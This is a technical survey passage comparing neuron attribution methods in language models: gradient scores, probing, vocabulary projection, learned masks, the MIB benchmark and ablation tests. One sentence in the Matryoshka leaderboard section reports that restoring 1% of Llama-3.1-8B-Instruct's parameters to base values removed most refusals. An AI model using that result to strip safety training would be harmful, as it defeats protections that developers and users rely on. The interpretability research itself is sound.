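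The paraphrase filter removes neurons tied to one wording, but always-on neurons pass it easily because they are selected for every phrasing. QRNCA's formula complements the filter because a neuron specific to one fact should recur across phrasings of that fact and be rare across other facts.

The 70% was only a starting value. For each type of fact, Dai and colleagues raised or lowered it in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The sets are small because of this procedure, so their size is not evidence that the model stores a fact in so few neurons.

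### Two studies of whole tasks

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, looked for neurons specific to legal reasoning in seven open-weight models. They used three legal benchmarks, covering Chinese, US and Swiss law, and four others on mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. They scored neurons by activation times gradient, with a zero baseline and the probability of the correct answer as the target, because this takes one backward pass per example and integrated gradients would have needed many. They averaged the signed scores over a training set, set the top 0.5% of neurons to zero, and measured accuracy on separate test questions. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

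Their units include more than what this report calls neurons. The list for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 5,570 entries, which implies about 1.11 million candidates. That number fits a count of every coordinate in the query, key and value vectors plus two values for each MLP neuron, probably the outputs of its gate and up rows. In Llama and in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, many of the selected units were in queries and keys.

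Accuracy fell in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and task, usually to nearly zero. The random control was less orderly, as these examples show:

| Model and task | Intact accuracy (%) | Selected units off | Random units off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 86.35 | 0.23 | 84.69 |
| Qwen3-14B, Chinese law | 68.37 | 0.10 | 66.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Chinese law | 24.97 | 0.0 | 46.41 |
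| Gemma-3-12b-it, Swiss law | 39.80 | 1.20 | 7.40 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, physical common sense | 11.21 | 23.07 | 38.85 |

In the Qwen rows, the scores clearly identify units that matter more than random ones. In the other rows, random ablation changes accuracy by 20 percentage points or more, sometimes upward, so accuracy there may depend on something fragile, such as the format of the answer. The near-zero results also suggest that the models lost more than legal or physical knowledge. The physical common-sense benchmark offers two choices per question, so guessing would get about half right. Llama fell from 83.03% to 0.0%, so it probably stopped giving usable answers.

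Units that every task needs could explain this. In Llama, 2,055 of the 5,570 selected units (37%) were on the lists for all seven tasks, compared with 316 of 5,529 in Qwen3-8B and none in GPT-OSS-20B. Before Onami and colleagues removed these shared units, ablating the units on one task's list in Llama or Qwen3-8B usually damaged most of the other tasks. Afterwards, it mainly damaged the task that the list came from. The shared units in Qwen3-8B evidently made a large difference, even though they were only 6% of those selected.

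The cutoff also affected the conclusion. Ablating the top 1% of neurons reduced accuracy to nearly zero on every task, while ablating the top 0.3% had a task-specific effect for only some combinations. Onami and colleagues chose 0.5% because specificity was clearest there, so their result probably overstates specificity somewhat. The three legal lists overlapped relatively strongly, and ablating one tended weakly to reduce accuracy on the other two. This is modest evidence for neurons that handle law across jurisdictions.

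Besides running ablations, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* compared the neuron lists of its 46 tasks, which cover language and formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, it summed signed attribution-patching scores over the prompt pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly. It then kept the top 0.1% of neurons with positive scores, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. It measured the similarity of two lists with the Jaccard index, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

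Tasks from the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. For lists of equal length, this means two tasks share about 23% and 6% of their neurons, respectively. The study repeated the comparison at other cutoffs. The last column of the table below gives the overlap expected between random lists.

| Neurons kept | Same domain | Different domains | Random lists |
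|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

The separation between domains is clearest at the top of the ranking and weakens as the lists grow, but even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than chance predicts. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains. Shared vocabulary and format might explain some of this, since seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two solved examples. To check this, the study repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which cannot do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2's lists separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. But GPT-2 is also much smaller, so it may represent the vocabulary less well.

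The baseline may be one reason shared neurons are much more prominent in the legal study. Its zero baseline also credits units that help the model give any answer at all, whereas a counterfactual baseline filters out many always-on neurons without a separate exclusion step. The two studies also differ in models, tasks and units, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the baseline contributes.

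### Checking that a list is stable

A list computed from one sample of prompts should largely reappear in another. Shilov and colleagues found that the groups their method discovers are sensitive to the data. Longer lists are generally more likely to change between samples because the scores near the cutoff are close together. If one saves each neuron's score on each prompt, comparing lists across samples takes no further backward passes. For 300 prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, these scores take about 550 megabytes when summed over positions.

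1. Split the prompts at random into two halves, make a list from each with the same rules, and compute the Jaccard index. Repeat with perhaps 20 different splits.
2. Draw many new samples of the original size from the prompts, with replacement, and record how often each neuron makes the list.
3. Split the prompts by content, for example with different nouns or templates in each half, and compare the lists again.

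If two lists of 200 neurons have 160 in common, the Jaccard index is 160/240, or 0.67. Two random lists of that length would share about 0.09 neurons on average. Almost any overlap exceeds that, so beating chance is too low a standard. The half-size samples are noisier than the full one, so the first step slightly understates the stability of the final list.

The second step shows which neurons are reliable. A neuron that appears in 98% of the samples belongs to a stable core, while one that appears in 55% is near the cutoff and could easily have been left out. Adding prompts helps with such cases, but slowly. If a neuron's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, going from 100 prompts to 400 only halves the standard error of its mean, from 0.05 to 0.025. Neurons whose means differ by only 0.01 would still swap ranks often.

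The third step can detect a list that depends on the template, which random splits miss because both halves contain that template. An always-on neuron will pass all three steps, so stability is a reason to trust the ranking, but it doesn't show that the neurons are specific to the task.

The overlap between halves also provides a baseline for comparing tasks. If two halves of the same task overlap by only 40%, a 13% overlap between two different tasks is about a third of that baseline, and the tasks are more alike than the raw figure suggests.

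## How gradient scores compare with other measures of importance

Activation times gradient multiplies the difference between a neuron's activation and its baseline by the output's sensitivity to that activation. Many other measures use only one of these quantities, while others test the neuron's effect directly instead of estimating it. Zhang and colleagues sort the methods for locating important components into six families: magnitude analysis, causal attribution, gradient detection, probing, vocabulary projection and circuit discovery. These families measure different things, so a neuron can rank near the top by one method and near the bottom by another.

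### Activation size and frequency

The simplest measure is a neuron's average absolute activation over a set of prompts, or the share of tokens on which it is active. Either can be computed for every neuron with one forward pass per prompt, and neither requires a target. But without a target, the ranking is the same whether one wants to explain why the model chose "are" or why it did not choose "is".

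Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, show that activation size can be a misleading measure of a neuron's importance. For each of 1,350 factual questions, they set the ten MLP neurons with the largest activations to zero. In GPT2-large, this raised the average probability of the right answer from 7.1% to 8.6%. They suggest that some very active neurons support competing answers. The result fits the comparison by Shilov and colleagues, in which groups chosen by activation alone did no better than shuffled groups.

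Activation frequency is more informative when one compares it across kinds of text. In 2024 Tang and colleagues used it to find language-specific neurons. For each language, they measured how often a neuron's nonlinearity gives a positive output, then divided these frequencies by their total so that they add up to 1. The neuron's score is the entropy of the resulting shares q,

H = −Σ q log q

which is low when one language has most of the total. Suppose a neuron is active on 40% of French tokens and on 5% of English and Chinese tokens. Its shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and its entropy is 0.64. A neuron that is equally active in all three languages has the highest possible entropy, 1.10. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, provided that they were active often enough in at least one language.

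The entropy measure needs only forward passes on text in each language, but it shows where a neuron is active, not what it does. A neuron that handles plural subjects in every language would have high entropy and be left off the list, even though a gradient score on French agreement sentences could rank it first. Conversely, a neuron may be active on all French text but have no effect on the verb.

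### Projecting output weights onto the vocabulary

A second family of measures uses what the neuron adds to the residual stream, without its activation. Let d_j be neuron j's column of W_down and e_w be token w's row of the unembedding matrix. Apart from the final normalisation, each unit of activation directly adds e_w · d_j to the logit of w. Sorting the vocabulary by this dot product gives the tokens that the neuron promotes. For one neuron in layer 29 of GPT2-large, Yu and Ananiadou found that the top tokens included Chile, Nicaragua, Finland and Ireland.

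This takes no prompts at all. Projecting every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B onto the whole vocabulary takes about as much computation as running the model on 30,000 tokens, and one has to do it only once. The projection cannot show whether the neuron is active on a given prompt, so researchers usually multiply it by the activation:

direct contribution = h_j · (e_w · d_j) / r

where r is the final normalisation factor. This is called direct logit attribution. It equals activation times gradient with a zero baseline, a logit as the target, and every path through later layers blocked. The further a neuron is from the output, the more this can differ from the ordinary gradient score.

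### Log-probability increase

Yu and Ananiadou, whose study appeared at the EMNLP conference in 2024, point out that a logit contribution is incomplete, because a neuron that raises every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. They also wanted the score to depend on what the residual stream already contains. Their score for neuron j is

log p(w | x + h_j d_j) − log p(w | x)

Here x is the residual stream after the attention block of the neuron's layer, and p(w | x) is the probability that token w would have if x were the model's final vector. The method stops the model partway, computes its prediction with and without the neuron's output, and takes the difference.

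One of their examples has a vocabulary of four tokens with logits 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the first token has a probability of 0.03. A neuron that adds 3 to the first logit and 1 to the others raises this to 0.20. A neuron that adds 6 to the first logit and 4 to the others has the same effect. Doubling the first neuron's activation, so that it adds 6 and 2, raises the probability to 0.64. The log-probability increases by 1.8 with the original activation and by 3.0 with the doubled one.

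For a small contribution, the score is close to a direct-effect gradient score with log probability as the target, but it evaluates the slope at the neuron's own layer rather than at the output. This can help with saturation, because predictions read from the middle layers are often still spread over several tokens when the final prediction is concentrated on one. The score also assumes that applying the unembedding matrix to an intermediate residual stream gives meaningful predictions, which is less plausible in early layers.

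#### The comparison with seven other scores

Yu and Ananiadou compared their score with seven others on questions from TriviaQA whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They used 1,350 sentences for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B, keeping only those where the model ranked the correct token among its ten most likely predictions and ahead of other words of its type. For each sentence and score, they zeroed the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons and reran the model.

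The metrics were the answer's probability, its log probability, and its mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which counts 1 when the right token ranks first, 1/2 when it ranks second, and so on. Lower values mean the attribution score found more important neurons.

| Score used to choose ten neurons | GPT2-large: MRR | Probability (%) | Log probability | Llama-7B: MRR | Probability (%) | Log probability |
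|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0.361 | 7.1 | −3.15 | 0.551 | 21.5 | −2.24 |
| Log-probability increase | 0.201 | 3.4 | −4.06 | 0.312 | 9.2 | −3.91 |
| Log probability from the neuron's output alone | 0.214 | 3.6 | −3.91 | 0.339 | 10.8 | −3.35 |
| Probability increase | 0.219 | 3.7 | −3.92 | 0.345 | 10.0 | −3.57 |
| Activation size ÷ answer's rank in the projection | 0.232 | 4.0 | −3.80 | 0.389 | 13.0 | −3.06 |
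| 1 ÷ answer's rank in the projection | 0.306 | 5.8 | −3.40 | 0.493 | 18.1 | −2.49 |
| Length of the output column | 0.363 | 7.1 | −3.14 | 0.549 | 21.3 | −2.25 |
| Activation size × length of the column | 0.394 | 8.1 | −3.06 | 0.523 | 22.6 | −2.39 |
| Activation size | 0.439 | 8.6 | −3.10 | 0.529 | 22.9 | −2.35 |

Log-probability increase came first on all three measures in both models, but its lead over the next two scores was modest. The gap was larger between scores that involve the answer token and scores that don't. For example, activation size was useless as a score on its own but fairly good when divided by the answer's rank.

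The choice between probability and log probability also affected which layers the neurons came from. In Llama-7B, the increase in probability selected neurons only from layers 23 to 31, while the increase in log probability selected some from as early as layer 17. To explain this, Yu and Ananiadou moved from the first residual vector to the last in 60 equal steps. The log probability rose roughly in a straight line over the first 40 steps, but most of the increase in probability came in the last 20.

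All eight scores use only forward passes. Yu and Ananiadou acknowledge that they did not test any gradient or patching method, so the study cannot show whether log-probability increase is better than activation times gradient. Both models are also old.

They also report that the scores of the top 100 MLP neurons add up to about as much as the scores of all MLP neurons. This observation is weaker than it looks. For language names in Llama-7B, the top 100 scores summed to 6.4 and all the scores to 2.5, but the positive scores alone summed to 77.4. The total is small because negative scores cancel nearly all of the positive ones, not because few neurons contribute.

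### Neurons that act through later neurons

Every measure based on output weights gives a low score to a neuron whose effect depends on later layers. Suppose neuron A in an early layer is active for "France", and its output has no component along the "Paris" direction. A later neuron B takes A's output as input, and each unit of B's activation adds 0.8 to the logit of "Paris". Suppose also that A's activation is 2 and B's is 1.5 times A's.

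| | Direct contribution | Activation × gradient | Fall in the logit if ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0 | 2 × (0.8 × 1.5) = 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Neuron B | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 2.4 |

Removing A destroys the answer as completely as removing B, but A's direct contribution is zero, and its log-probability increase would also be about zero. Yu and Ananiadou conclude that all the important neurons that contribute directly to a prediction are in deep layers. We would expect roughly this result from a measure of direct contribution, whatever the earlier layers do.

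They therefore add a second score. They call neurons like B "value neurons" and neurons like A "query neurons". Let k_B be the row of input weights that B multiplies with the residual stream. Because the residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs, A's share of B's input is

k_B · (h_A d_A)

Neurons with the largest products do the most to activate B. The same calculation works for value neurons inside attention heads, which Yu and Ananiadou define by the columns of a head's output matrix.

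Their results suggest that MLP neurons in shallow and middle layers activate attention neurons in middle and deep layers, which then activate the MLP value neurons. Zeroing 1,000 shallow query neurons for each sentence lowered the right answer's probability by 95% in both models, compared with 1.1% for random neurons. Zeroing 300 value neurons (200 in attention and 100 in MLPs) lowered it by more than 99%. However, random neurons are a weak control because most are barely active on any one prompt. Zeroing 1,000 very active early neurons might damage almost any prediction.

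Query neurons also seem harder to interpret than value neurons and less consistent across prompts. Most value neurons promote tokens related to the answer, but only a few query neurons do. In Llama-7B, an average of 42 value neurons ranked in the top 300 on more than half of the sentences with the same type of answer, compared with 16 query neurons. A list averaged over prompts would therefore miss more of the query neurons.

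The query score is one factor of the derivative that a backward pass computes. By the chain rule, the part of A's gradient that passes through B is

∂target/∂h_B · g′ · (k_B · d_A)

where g′ is the slope of B's nonlinearity. The query score uses only the last factor, multiplied by A's activation. It therefore cannot vanish when g′ is near zero. But someone has to choose the value neurons first, and longer chains need another round for each link. The formula also gives each neuron one row of input weights, whereas a gated model such as Llama-7B has two. A single backward pass includes all such links and adds up every path. RelP keeps these links too, except where a neuron acts through attention weights.

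### Probing

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from the model's activations. To look for plural neurons, one would run the model on labelled sentences, save the activations, and train the probe to distinguish singular from plural subjects. One then ranks neurons by the size of their weights in the probe, or by how well a classifier performs using each neuron alone. This takes only one forward pass per labelled sentence, since the probe trains on the saved activations.

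Probing measures what information a neuron carries, not whether the model uses it. In the earlier example with "The parents", a probe could not distinguish singular from plural subjects using neuron A, whose activation was the same for both, but it could separate the two sentences perfectly using neuron B. A third neuron might have the same activations as B but a gradient of zero. A probe would rate it as highly as B, even though ablating it would not affect the verb.

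If two neurons always have proportional activations, the data cannot determine how a probe should divide weight between them, so the division depends on details of the training. A probe with more neurons than labelled examples can also fit the labels by chance. Limiting the probe to a few neurons makes this less likely, but does not show that the model uses those neurons.

Probing is still useful when there is no obvious output to differentiate, such as when someone wants to know where a model represents that a statement is false. Researchers can use it to find candidate neurons, then check them with a gradient score or an ablation. With a counterfactual baseline, activation times gradient already includes something like the probe's information, because a neuron scores zero if its activation is the same on the original and counterfactual prompts.

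### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The measures so far rank neurons one at a time, but people usually want a set that works together. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) tests how well a ranking produces such sets. Its circuit-finding part covers 12 combinations of model and task. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the tasks are choosing between two names, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, and easy and hard science exam questions.

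MIB scores whole components (attention heads, MLP blocks and the input) or the connections between them, not neurons. For each ranking it keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%, and gives everything else its value from a counterfactual prompt. It then computes each circuit's sufficiency F from the logit difference. The main score, CPR, is the area under the curve of F against the fraction kept, p:

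CPR = Σ_i ½ (p_{i+1} − p_i)(F_i + F_{i+1})

A circuit that matched the intact model at every size would score 0.999. *Matryoshka attribution* identifies two problems with this score, one of which is that sufficiency can exceed 1, so high values at some sizes can offset failures at others.

The other problem is that the axis is linear, while the sizes are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Seven of the ten sizes keep 10% or less, so they cover only a tenth of the axis, while half of the axis lies between the last two sizes, 50% and 100%. If a random ranking has a sufficiency of 0 until everything is kept, its area over that half is ½ × 0.5 × (0 + 1) = 0.25. It therefore scores about 0.25 just because the last circuit is the whole model.

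The paper proposes compactness as an additional measure. It is the share of prompts on which the circuit still prefers the original prompt's answer to the counterfactual one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Exaggerating the logit difference doesn't raise the score, and small circuits count as much as large ones, so compactness is a better measure for someone who wants a short list of neurons.

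#### Why exact interventions do not give the best ranking

One-by-one patching measures exactly what attribution patching estimates, but it did not give the best possible ranking in the validation results in *Matryoshka attribution*, which cover whole components.

| Ranking | Average CPR | Passes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 0.46 | 100–1,000 backward |
| RelP | 0.72 | 100–1,000 backward |
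| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 500–5,000 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 1,000–10,000 backward |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 100–1,000 backward |
| One-by-one patching into the original run | 1.15 | 63,000–144,000 forward |
| One-by-one patching into the counterfactual run | 0.28 | 63,000–144,000 forward |

Copying single values from the original prompt into the counterfactual run did barely better than chance. This would be expected if the behaviour requires several components at once, since restoring only one does little. Copying single values from the counterfactual run into the original run worked much better, but ten-step integrated gradients still beat it with far less computation. Changing one value at a time misses backup components and other interactions. Integrated gradients can capture some of these when its path changes the values together.

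RelP scored low here, although it had strong results for neurons in the work of Arora and colleagues. AttnLRP, a related method from 2024, lets the gradient pass through attention weights and halves it at the products inside attention. Unfreezing the attention weights in RelP without this halving raised its average only to 0.85, so the frozen weights do not explain the whole gap. Thirty integration steps averaged 1.29, no better than ten.

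### Learned masks

A learned mask assigns each component a number between 0 and 1 and blends the component's actual and counterfactual values in that proportion. Training leaves the model's weights fixed and adjusts only these numbers, so that the model keeps its behaviour while a penalty pushes as many of them as possible towards 0. Because the components change together during training, a mask can account for redundancy that interventions on single components miss.

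An ordinary mask gives one set of components, not a ranking. The strength of the penalty determines the set's size, so getting sets of ten sizes requires training at least ten masks. *Matryoshka attribution* estimates that such a sweep takes about 50 times as much compute with two existing methods, DBM and Node Pruning, as with its own method. The sets from the two existing methods were almost nested. On average, 97% of the components in a smaller DBM set were also in the larger one, compared with 90% for Node Pruning. This suggests that a single ranking can work for all sizes.

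#### Learning an order

*Matryoshka attribution*, a paper from September 2026 whose first author also led the work on sparse neuron circuits, trains that ordering directly. All scores start at 0. Each training step does the following:

1. Choose a prompt pair and a random number k of components to keep.
2. Give component j the weight α_j = σ(s_j + c), where s_j is its score, σ is the logistic function, and the constant c makes the weights add up to k.
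3. Run the model on the original prompt, setting each component to α_j times its own value plus (1 − α_j) times its counterfactual value.
4. Use the gradient of the logit difference to update the scores.

For three components with scores 2, 0 and −2, keeping one gives weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and keeping two gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every weight rises with k, the number of components kept, so a component never drops out as the circuit grows. Each circuit therefore contains the smaller ones, like Russian dolls, which explains the name.

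The first step is closely related to the basic gradient score. Since all scores are 0, every weight equals t = k/N, where N is the number of components. The derivative of the target with respect to a weight is the difference between the component's own and counterfactual values, times the gradient. This is activation times gradient, measured on a run in which every component is partly replaced. Write it as a_j(t). Because the weights must still add up to k, raising one lowers the others, and the update subtracts the average:

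first change in s_j ∝ t(1 − t) · [a_j(t) − average of a(t)]

After one step, components rank by activation times gradient at that point. Because k is random, the expected change is an average over all values of t from 0 to 1. This average is integrated gradients, except that it weights the middle of the path most heavily and subtracts the mean.

Any advantage over integrated gradients must therefore come from the later steps. The results support this, since a variant labelled as having no learning performed about the same as integrated gradients on neurons. That variant presumably adds up first-step gradients without letting the scores change the masks.

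This derivation assumes plain gradient descent. The optimiser Adam rescales each update, and with its usual settings the first step depends only on whether a component is above or below average, not by how much. This made the method clearly worse on neurons, and it ranked the layer-18 arithmetic neurons that Feucht and colleagues had identified no better than chance. Unlike gradient scores, the method therefore depends on an optimiser setting. Raising one constant in Adam from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² made it match or outperform integrated gradients.

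#### The leaderboard result

The paper reports that its method ranks first on MIB's official leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. This result is for connections between components and was measured on a secret test set.

A circuit that reproduces the model exactly would score 0.999, so with a score of 5.6 the selected connections must produce much larger logit differences than the intact model. Training encourages this because it maximises the quantity that CPR measures. On the public validation set, the standard version averaged 6.59 on connections, and five-step integrated gradients averaged 1.56. On compactness, integrated gradients scored higher, at 0.93 against 0.83 for the standard version. A version that trains mostly on small circuits also did better on compactness than the standard one.

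The training objective also made a large difference to CPR in an experiment on whole components. CPR averaged 1.67 over ten tasks when training on the logit difference, and 0.98 when training on the KL divergence from the original output. Compactness was 0.52 in both cases. A CPR close to 1 is arguably better for explaining what the model actually does.

The method can also rank weight changes from fine-tuning. For example, restoring 1% of the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to their base-model values removed most refusals and largely preserved the model's capabilities.

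### Results for individual neurons

*Matryoshka attribution* extends the benchmark to MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and scores each neuron separately at each token position. The eight tasks are four on subject–verb agreement and four on arithmetic (addition, months, weekdays and hours). Every trained or gradient method in the table was allowed about 5,000 backward passes per task. Each number is an average over the four agreement tasks or the four arithmetic tasks.

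| Ranking | CPR: agreement | CPR: arithmetic | Compactness: agreement | Compactness: arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 1.77 | 1.21 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.81 | 1.13 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| AttnLRP | 1.92 | 1.34 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Node Pruning | 2.90 | 2.80 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| DBM | 6.05 | 3.48 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Matryoshka method, all sizes equally likely | 6.50 | 5.94 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
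| Matryoshka method, small sizes more likely | 4.66 | 3.13 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Random order | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The compactness columns matter more for a short list of neurons. On compactness, integrated gradients is nearly as good as the best learned ordering, and slightly better on addition (0.51 against 0.49). The two ordinary masks do much worse, probably because training at a single size provides little information about how to rank the neurons.

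The ranking of the gradient methods depends on the task. On agreement, a single gradient is only slightly less compact than ten-step integrated gradients. On addition, the single gradient reaches 0.27 and integrated gradients 0.51, so averaging along a path is worth the extra passes there. By CPR, however, the single gradient beats integrated gradients on all four arithmetic tasks. The results of the mask methods also vary by task. DBM almost matches the Matryoshka method's CPR on agreement after a prepositional phrase (7.40 against 7.66) but gets less than half its CPR on hours (1.94 against 4.41). Node Pruning scores 1.61 on verbs inside a relative clause, below all three gradient methods.

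Activation times gradient is also much more reliable for neurons than for larger components. When the same paper used it to rank whole attention heads and MLP blocks on the arithmetic tasks, the CPR was 0.14, slightly below that of a random order. For neurons, the CPR was between 1.00 and 1.60.

The neuron comparison doesn't include RelP. The most similar method it tests is AttnLRP, which beat integrated gradients on CPR but not on compactness, except on one agreement task, where its score was only 0.01 lower. The ranking of methods could also change with the type of ablation. Expected gradients was one of the stronger methods when the paper patched in counterfactual values, but AttnLRP did much better than it under zero ablation.

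### The measures side by side

The compute figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B and count a backward pass as two forward passes. A counterfactual baseline adds one forward pass per prompt to the gradient methods.

| Measure | Cost in forward passes | Data needed | Effects captured | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation size or frequency | 1 per prompt | Any text | None; shows only when a neuron is active | Whether the neuron affects the answer |
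| Entropy across languages | 1 per text | Text in each language | None; shows where a neuron is active | Neurons that all languages share |
| Vocabulary projection | None per prompt | None, only the weights | Direct effect per unit of activation | Whether the neuron is active; effects through later layers |
| Log-probability increase | 1 per prompt, plus one projection per neuron | Prompts with a known answer | Direct effect on the prediction at the neuron's own layer | Neurons that act through later ones |
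| Probing | 1 per example, plus training the probe | Labelled examples | None; shows what information a neuron carries | Whether the model uses the information |
| One-by-one ablation or patching | 458,752 per prompt | Prompts, or prompt pairs for patching | Exact total effect of one neuron | Redundant neurons and other interactions |
| Ordinary learned mask | About 4 per step, for thousands of steps at each size | Prompt pairs | Joint effects at one circuit size | The order of neurons within the set |
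| Matryoshka method | About 4 per step, for about 5,000 steps | Prompt pairs | Joint effects at all circuit sizes | The effect of any single neuron; sensitive to optimiser settings |
| Activation × gradient | 3 per prompt | Prompts and a target | Estimated total effect of one neuron | Effects hidden by saturation or cancellation |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps along the inputs | 30 per prompt | Prompt pairs and a target | A share of the joint effect | The effect of ablating one neuron alone |
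| RelP | 3 per prompt | Prompts and a target | Estimated effect with attention weights and normalisation fixed | Neurons that change where attention goes |

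## Testing the neurons that a score selects

An attribution score predicts how changing a neuron would affect the model's output, so checking it means making the change and rerunning the model. Testing a list of selected neurons takes little computation, because most of the useful tests change all of them at once.

### The procedure

Settle the list first, and test it only on prompts that had no part in making it.

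1. Collect two kinds of held-out prompts: some that put new words into the original template, and some that call for the same behaviour in a different kind of sentence.
2. Run the necessity test. Ablate the whole list, using the baseline that the score used, and record how far the target falls.
3. Run the sufficiency test. Keep the list and ablate the other neurons in the same layers. Then ablate everything in those layers, including the list. If the answer survives even that, the layers do not matter for these prompts, and any list would have passed.
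4. Repeat both tests with, say, 99 random lists. Each should have as many neurons in every layer as the real list, with activations of about the same size.
5. With the list ablated, measure the model's loss on ordinary text and its accuracy on an unrelated task with the same format.
6. Steer the neurons by multiplying their activations by factors between 0 and 2, and see whether the output moves as the score predicts.

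Without matching activations, the comparison may show only that active neurons matter more than inactive ones.

The check on unrelated behaviour is needed because a list of neurons can pass the necessity test when disabling them simply breaks the model. This probably happened to Llama in the legal-reasoning study by Onami and colleagues.

Different failures have different likely causes:

| Result | Likely explanation |
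|---|---|
| The list works on the scoring prompts but not on held-out ones | It depends on particular words or on the template |
| Ablating the list does little, but keeping only the list preserves the answer | Backup neurons outside the list can do the same job |
| Ablating the list destroys the answer, but keeping only the list does not preserve it | The behaviour also needs neurons that the list lacks, often earlier ones that drive those on it |
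| Neither test works | The score missed the important neurons, or the behaviour depends on attention or on very many neurons |
| Matched random lists do as much damage | The layers are fragile, and the selected neurons are nothing special |
| Unrelated behaviour suffers as much | The list contains neurons that most tasks use |
| Ablation lowers the target, but amplification does not raise it | The output is saturated, or something else limits it |

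### Redundancy in the neurons behind "an"

One of the neuron groups that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B makes the model follow the article "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. It has six neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's most likely next word is "essential", with a probability of 75%. With the group ablated, the most likely next word is "crucial", which fits the meaning of the sentence but is ungrammatical after "an".

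The group passed the tests for necessity and sufficiency on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". That shows the group is specific to the article, but not how often the model relies on it. Shilov and colleagues therefore drew another 8,000 prompts that end in "an", whether or not the group passed the tests on them. They measured how much each intervention changed the next-token distribution (the KL divergence) and the probability of the model's original first choice, which averaged 0.57.

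| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Mean change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Ablate all MLP neurons except four always-on ones | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Ablate all except the six and the four always-on ones | 0.053 | 0.08 |

If a model were certain of its next token, a divergence of 4.99 would mean that the token's probability had fallen to 0.7%, and a divergence of 0.053 would mean that it was still 95%. Six of the 86,016 neurons in these layers, plus the four always-on ones, therefore preserve most of what the layers contribute on such prompts. Ablating six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged, but this control is weak because the random neurons were not matched for activation.

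Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in the same layers. Presumably some of the others promote words that fit the context but begin with a consonant, and the six normally outweigh them. Removing the six made little difference on a few prompts, such as "to give you an", where the stock phrase already calls for "example".

#### Removing one neuron at a time

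Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the group passes. In every run they also ablated the other MLP neurons in the six layers, except the always-on ones, so that these other neurons could not compensate for a missing member of the group.

| Group members kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
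| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron restores most of the behaviour by itself, yet removing it or any other single neuron from the full group of six changes almost nothing. Someone who ablated the neurons one at a time would conclude that all six are unimportant, although together they matter a lot. Shilov and colleagues call this pattern redundant voting.

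Activation times gradient has the same weakness. These six neurons were probably selected only because the method takes five neurons from every layer and identifies those that repeatedly appear together across millions of prompts. A fixed cutoff on one prompt could easily have missed them.

In other groups, removing a single neuron can have a large effect. One group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 copies a name from earlier in the text, such as the "Delta" in Delta.exe. Removing one layer 23 neuron from that group raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A large effect from a single ablation is therefore good evidence that the neuron matters, but a small effect doesn't show that it is unimportant.

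Testing every subset of n neurons takes 2ⁿ runs, or about a million for 20 neurons. For longer lists, it is more practical to remove neurons cumulatively in order of score and watch where the target starts to fall. Ablating random halves of the list several times also helps, because redundant neurons will sometimes be removed together.

#### How many prompts such groups explain

Shilov and colleagues looked for groups of neurons in 10 million prompts and tested them on about 10 million others. On 10.3% of the held-out prompts, at least one group of up to 128 neurons was both necessary and sufficient within at least one layer. The share fell to 8.7% when a single group had to meet both conditions in four or more layers, and to 3.3% for twelve or more. Groups of at most 16 neurons met the conditions on 6.7% of prompts.

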